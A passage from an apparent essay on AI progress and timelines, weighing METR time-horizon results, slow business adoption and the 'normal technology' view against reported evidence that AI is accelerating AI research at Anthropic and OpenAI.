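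If a model reaches a 167-hour horizon in 2027, it could do about half of a set of month-long, clearly specified software projects. That would be an enormous achievement. The model would come close to Brockman's jagged system but fall far short of the expert panel's, which must excel in every mainly non-physical occupation. METR says even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

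### More code, and not much more software

If AI made software much easier to produce, there should be much more of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

These two numbers are consistent if coding is about 36% of the work and the rest takes as long as before. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. Producing code 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, unless AI could also take over the other work. The flat downloads are more worrying for enthusiasts, because they suggest that users may not have wanted the extra software.

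Adoption has also been slow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports Census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half would be using it by about mid-2031. New technologies often spread faster once they are established, so the date may be earlier, but the share is growing far more slowly than a doubling every four months. Faster, Please! argued in May, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade companies to let agents work unsupervised.

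The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put such facts at the centre of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and workers around it, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing better methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt the products. They expect the later stages to limit the pace of change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A time horizon measures only the first stage, so in their view it can double many times before most workers notice much difference.

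In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania describes a reply from the pseudonymous critic Mouthy Infidel, who argues that several measures of AI ability are growing exponentially and that extending them gives very short timelines. Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology, prefers to look at market indicators. The two kinds of measure are reasonable for different questions. Slow adoption is good evidence that AI won't transform the economy next year, but a laboratory could build AGI while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt earlier models.

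A stronger reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for other firms to adopt AI. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain uses its own systems to do its research, so the slow spread of AI elsewhere makes little difference. Real AI companies have been quick to adopt their own products. The typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption doesn't apply well to such a company. They would need to show that AI research has its own bottlenecks.

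### AI that does AI research

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling, or two years of progress in one, as a threshold for stricter security and monitoring. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

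The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

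METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by the summer. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August report was 1.97, which is technically "not yet" 2. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic now says in the filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold. The admission deserves some weight because it commits Anthropic to expensive precautions, though it may also appeal to investors.

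The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in scores to a single jump in ability, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors and such runs tend to bring one. 80,000 Hours explains that if the jump is treated separately, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that its newer unreleased models don't. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

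Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence weakens the argument from measured trends, whose great advantage was that anyone could check it. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but depends on the company for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

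Some of the evidence that did appear is weak. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not lead to better models, perhaps because experiments still have to wait for computers. They may also have overestimated the gain. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

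OpenAI's results don't show a doubling. Its internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the field. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests. OpenAI also said in September, in the first instalment of *Research acceleration*, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. Its agents succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of the work of writing the software that serves finished models to users.

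METR's own test of research ability gave modest results too. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to reduce it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training faster by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. Each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work, so AI was competitive only on small budgets. However, the volunteers had already made the easy improvements, and Anthropic's unreleased models are newer than any METR tested.

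Several forecasters nevertheless changed their minds after METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who early in 2026 expected full automation of coding in 2029, wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a much smaller speed-up and now thought superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. They were right to revise their forecasts after a result they hadn't expected. But an intelligence explosion requires a series of speed-ups at ever shorter intervals, and METR has so far measured a single doubling of pace, on the tasks where AI does best.

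How soon that series could begin depends heavily on whether AI can supply good research ideas as well as carry them out. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.
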